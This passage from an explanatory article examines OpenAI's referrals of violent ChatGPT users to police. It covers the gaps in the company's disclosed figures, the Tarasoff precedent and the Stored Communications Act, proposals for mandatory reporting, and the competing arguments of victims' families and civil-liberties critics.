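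### What do 200 referrals show?

On 30 October 2026, OpenAI said it had made more than 200 referrals in the third quarter and that they were "making a positive difference in disrupting violent plots". Rijo notes that the company did not disclose the countries involved, the kinds of threat, the number of arrests or any figure for an earlier quarter.

The examples don't supply the missing information. The Brazilian farmer's case shows what followed one referral, but that referral can't be among the 200 from the third quarter. His 54 days in custody ended on 13 August, so they must have begun in June, and OpenAI must have reported him before the quarter started.

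ChatGPT has roughly 900 million users, so 200 referrals amount to about one for every 4.5 million of them. That is very few, considering that schools in Florida assess nearly one pupil in a hundred for threats in a single year. The low rate might mean that OpenAI reports only the clearest dangers, or that it misses most of them. These figures would help to settle which is true:

| Figure | What it would show |
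|---|---|
| Accounts that software flagged and staff reviewed | How much human reading lies behind each referral |
| Accounts banned for violence but not referred | How many people are in the position of the Tumbler Ridge shooter in June 2025 |
| Referrals by kind of threat | Whether any concern mass attacks, or most concern partners and relatives |
| What the police found | How often there was a weapon, a plan or a person in danger |
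| Referrals in which the police found no danger | The rate of false alarms, and what happened to those people |
| Known attackers whose accounts the company had not referred | The rate of misses |

The last of these is the most important and probably the most embarrassing to publish. Whenever somebody commits a mass attack, OpenAI could check whether the attacker had an account, as it did after the shooting at Florida State University, and report whether its software or staff had ever flagged that account. Without such a count, outsiders could learn very little from a rise in referrals, since a company can double its referrals just by lowering its threshold.

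Some of the other figures are hard to collect. The police may never tell the company what they found, and a finding of "no danger" can mean either that the report was wrong or that a police visit calmed the person down. Even an incomplete breakdown would be much more informative than a total.

OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report every six months. According to Rijo, the first will cover July to December 2026, but the company has not committed to publishing referrals by country or the number of bans. It has promised anonymised examples and "relevant data", which leaves it free to publish only what makes it look good.

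OpenAI does publish the number of requests it receives from governments. These differ from referrals, in which the company approaches the authorities. From July to December 2025, OpenAI received 10 emergency requests and disclosed data in response to one. In the first half of 2026 it received 28, according to its *Trust & transparency* page. Because officials initiate these requests, the increase doesn't show that the company is finding more dangerous users.

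### Does a company have to warn anyone?

The best-known American precedent comes from psychotherapy. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a University of California clinic, told his psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, whom the psychologist could easily have identified. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him and let him go, and nobody warned Tarasoff or her family. Two months later he killed her. In *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence must take reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

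People often cite the case as a reason for companies to call the police, although the psychologist did call them and the call failed. The court found that the woman in danger had not been protected.

The precedent fits AI companies poorly in some respects. The duty arises from the special relationship between a therapist and a patient the therapist has examined, and many states later limited it to threats against an identifiable victim. An AI company hasn't examined its users, and it may be unable to identify a victim when a user talks about shooting people in general. But the comparison is stronger once an employee has read a user's conversations and judged them serious enough for a ban, because the company has then assessed that particular person.

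Federal law is more permissive. The Stored Communications Act generally forbids providers to disclose the contents of users' communications. But it allows them, without requiring them, to tell the authorities if they believe in good faith that an emergency involving a danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay. OpenAI (2026) applies a similar test when a government asks for data in an emergency. A cautious lawyer might read "without delay" as a reason to report only imminent dangers, which would help explain thresholds like OpenAI's.

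The Act may not cover chatbots. Judge Corley found that OpenAI had not shown that the Act applied to ChatGPT, but she was deciding only whether to seal documents, so her finding does not settle the question. If other courts agree with her, the Act would not stop companies from reporting less urgent dangers, but it also would not protect users from other disclosures.

Congress could require referrals. In May 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI employees had raised alarms over violence the company had failed to report. AI Law Wiki's *OpenAI Violence Reporting Failures May 2026* (2026) suggests that the news could speed up work on existing proposals for AI safety reporting. It also says that social media platforms, unlike chatbots, have established standards for reporting threats under laws such as Section 230. That is misleading, since Section 230 mainly protects platforms from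 liability for what their users post and does not require them to report threats.

Proposals for "safety reporting" may also concern something other than referrals of users. California's SB 53, for example, requires the largest AI developers to tell a state office about critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control over a model. It does not require them to report a user who talks about shooting people.

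Child protection law suggests what mandatory referrals might look like. American companies must report apparent child sexual abuse material that they become aware of, and OpenAI makes about 300 of these reports for every referral to the police over violence. Software can match an image against known illegal material, but there is no comparable test for whether someone means what they write. A company that could be penalized for failing to report, but not for reporting mistakenly, would have a strong incentive to send the police anything doubtful.

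### The families' case and the critics' case

To the families in Tumbler Ridge, OpenAI clearly should have called the police in June 2025. Its staff had found the shooter's conversations alarming enough to end the shooter's access to ChatGPT. A phone call would have taken very little effort, and the RCMP could have compared what the company knew with its own records. If the shooter had been harmless, an officer would have wasted an afternoon. OpenAI kept the information to itself, and the mistake harmed people who had never used ChatGPT.

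They can also answer the usual privacy objection by pointing out that OpenAI was already reading the conversations, so the user had lost her privacy before anybody considered a referral. By then, the main benefit to her of OpenAI's silence was avoiding a visit from the police.

Civil-liberties critics worry about innocent users being reported, as happened to a father in San Francisco whose case Kashmir Hill described in the New York Times in 2022. He had photographed his small son's infected genitals for a doctor. Google's software flagged the pictures, a reviewer agreed and the company reported him. The police investigated and concluded that he had committed no crime, but Google refused to restore his account, and he lost years of email and photographs. Jon Callas of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warned that there could be many more cases like it.

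A mistaken report of violence could do more damage than that. Officers who expect an armed attacker may arrive with guns drawn at the home of somebody who is suicidal or psychotic. Reports also cross borders, as when the FBI passed OpenAI's information to Brazil. Critics can reasonably ask what would happen if a company sent a user's violent remarks about a dictator to that dictator's police.

The critics' other main argument is that people who fear a report will stop confiding. A patient who keeps violent thoughts from a therapist can't get help with them, and the same may be true of someone who can talk only to a chatbot. The laws that followed *Tarasoff* provide some evidence for this. In *Doing Their Duty* (2014), the economist Griffin Edwards compared American states over time and estimated that requiring therapists to warn potential victims had increased homicides by about 5%. Patients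 may have kept quiet, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. One study can't settle the matter, because states that adopted such laws may have differed in other ways, and a chatbot that flatters a violent user may do less good than a therapist. But the estimate is a reason not to assume that a duty to report would save lives.

The critics and the families are partly arguing about different users. The critics' case is strongest against searching more conversations or reporting people whom only a machine has flagged. It is much weaker for the few users whom a company has banned after an employee read their conversations and judged them dangerous. The families are right that a company needs a better reason to stay silent about these users than that they named no date for an attack. A company could address much of the families' complaint without reading any more chats, by having someone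 trained in threat assessment decide whom to tell about each banned user and by checking afterwards what happened to those users.
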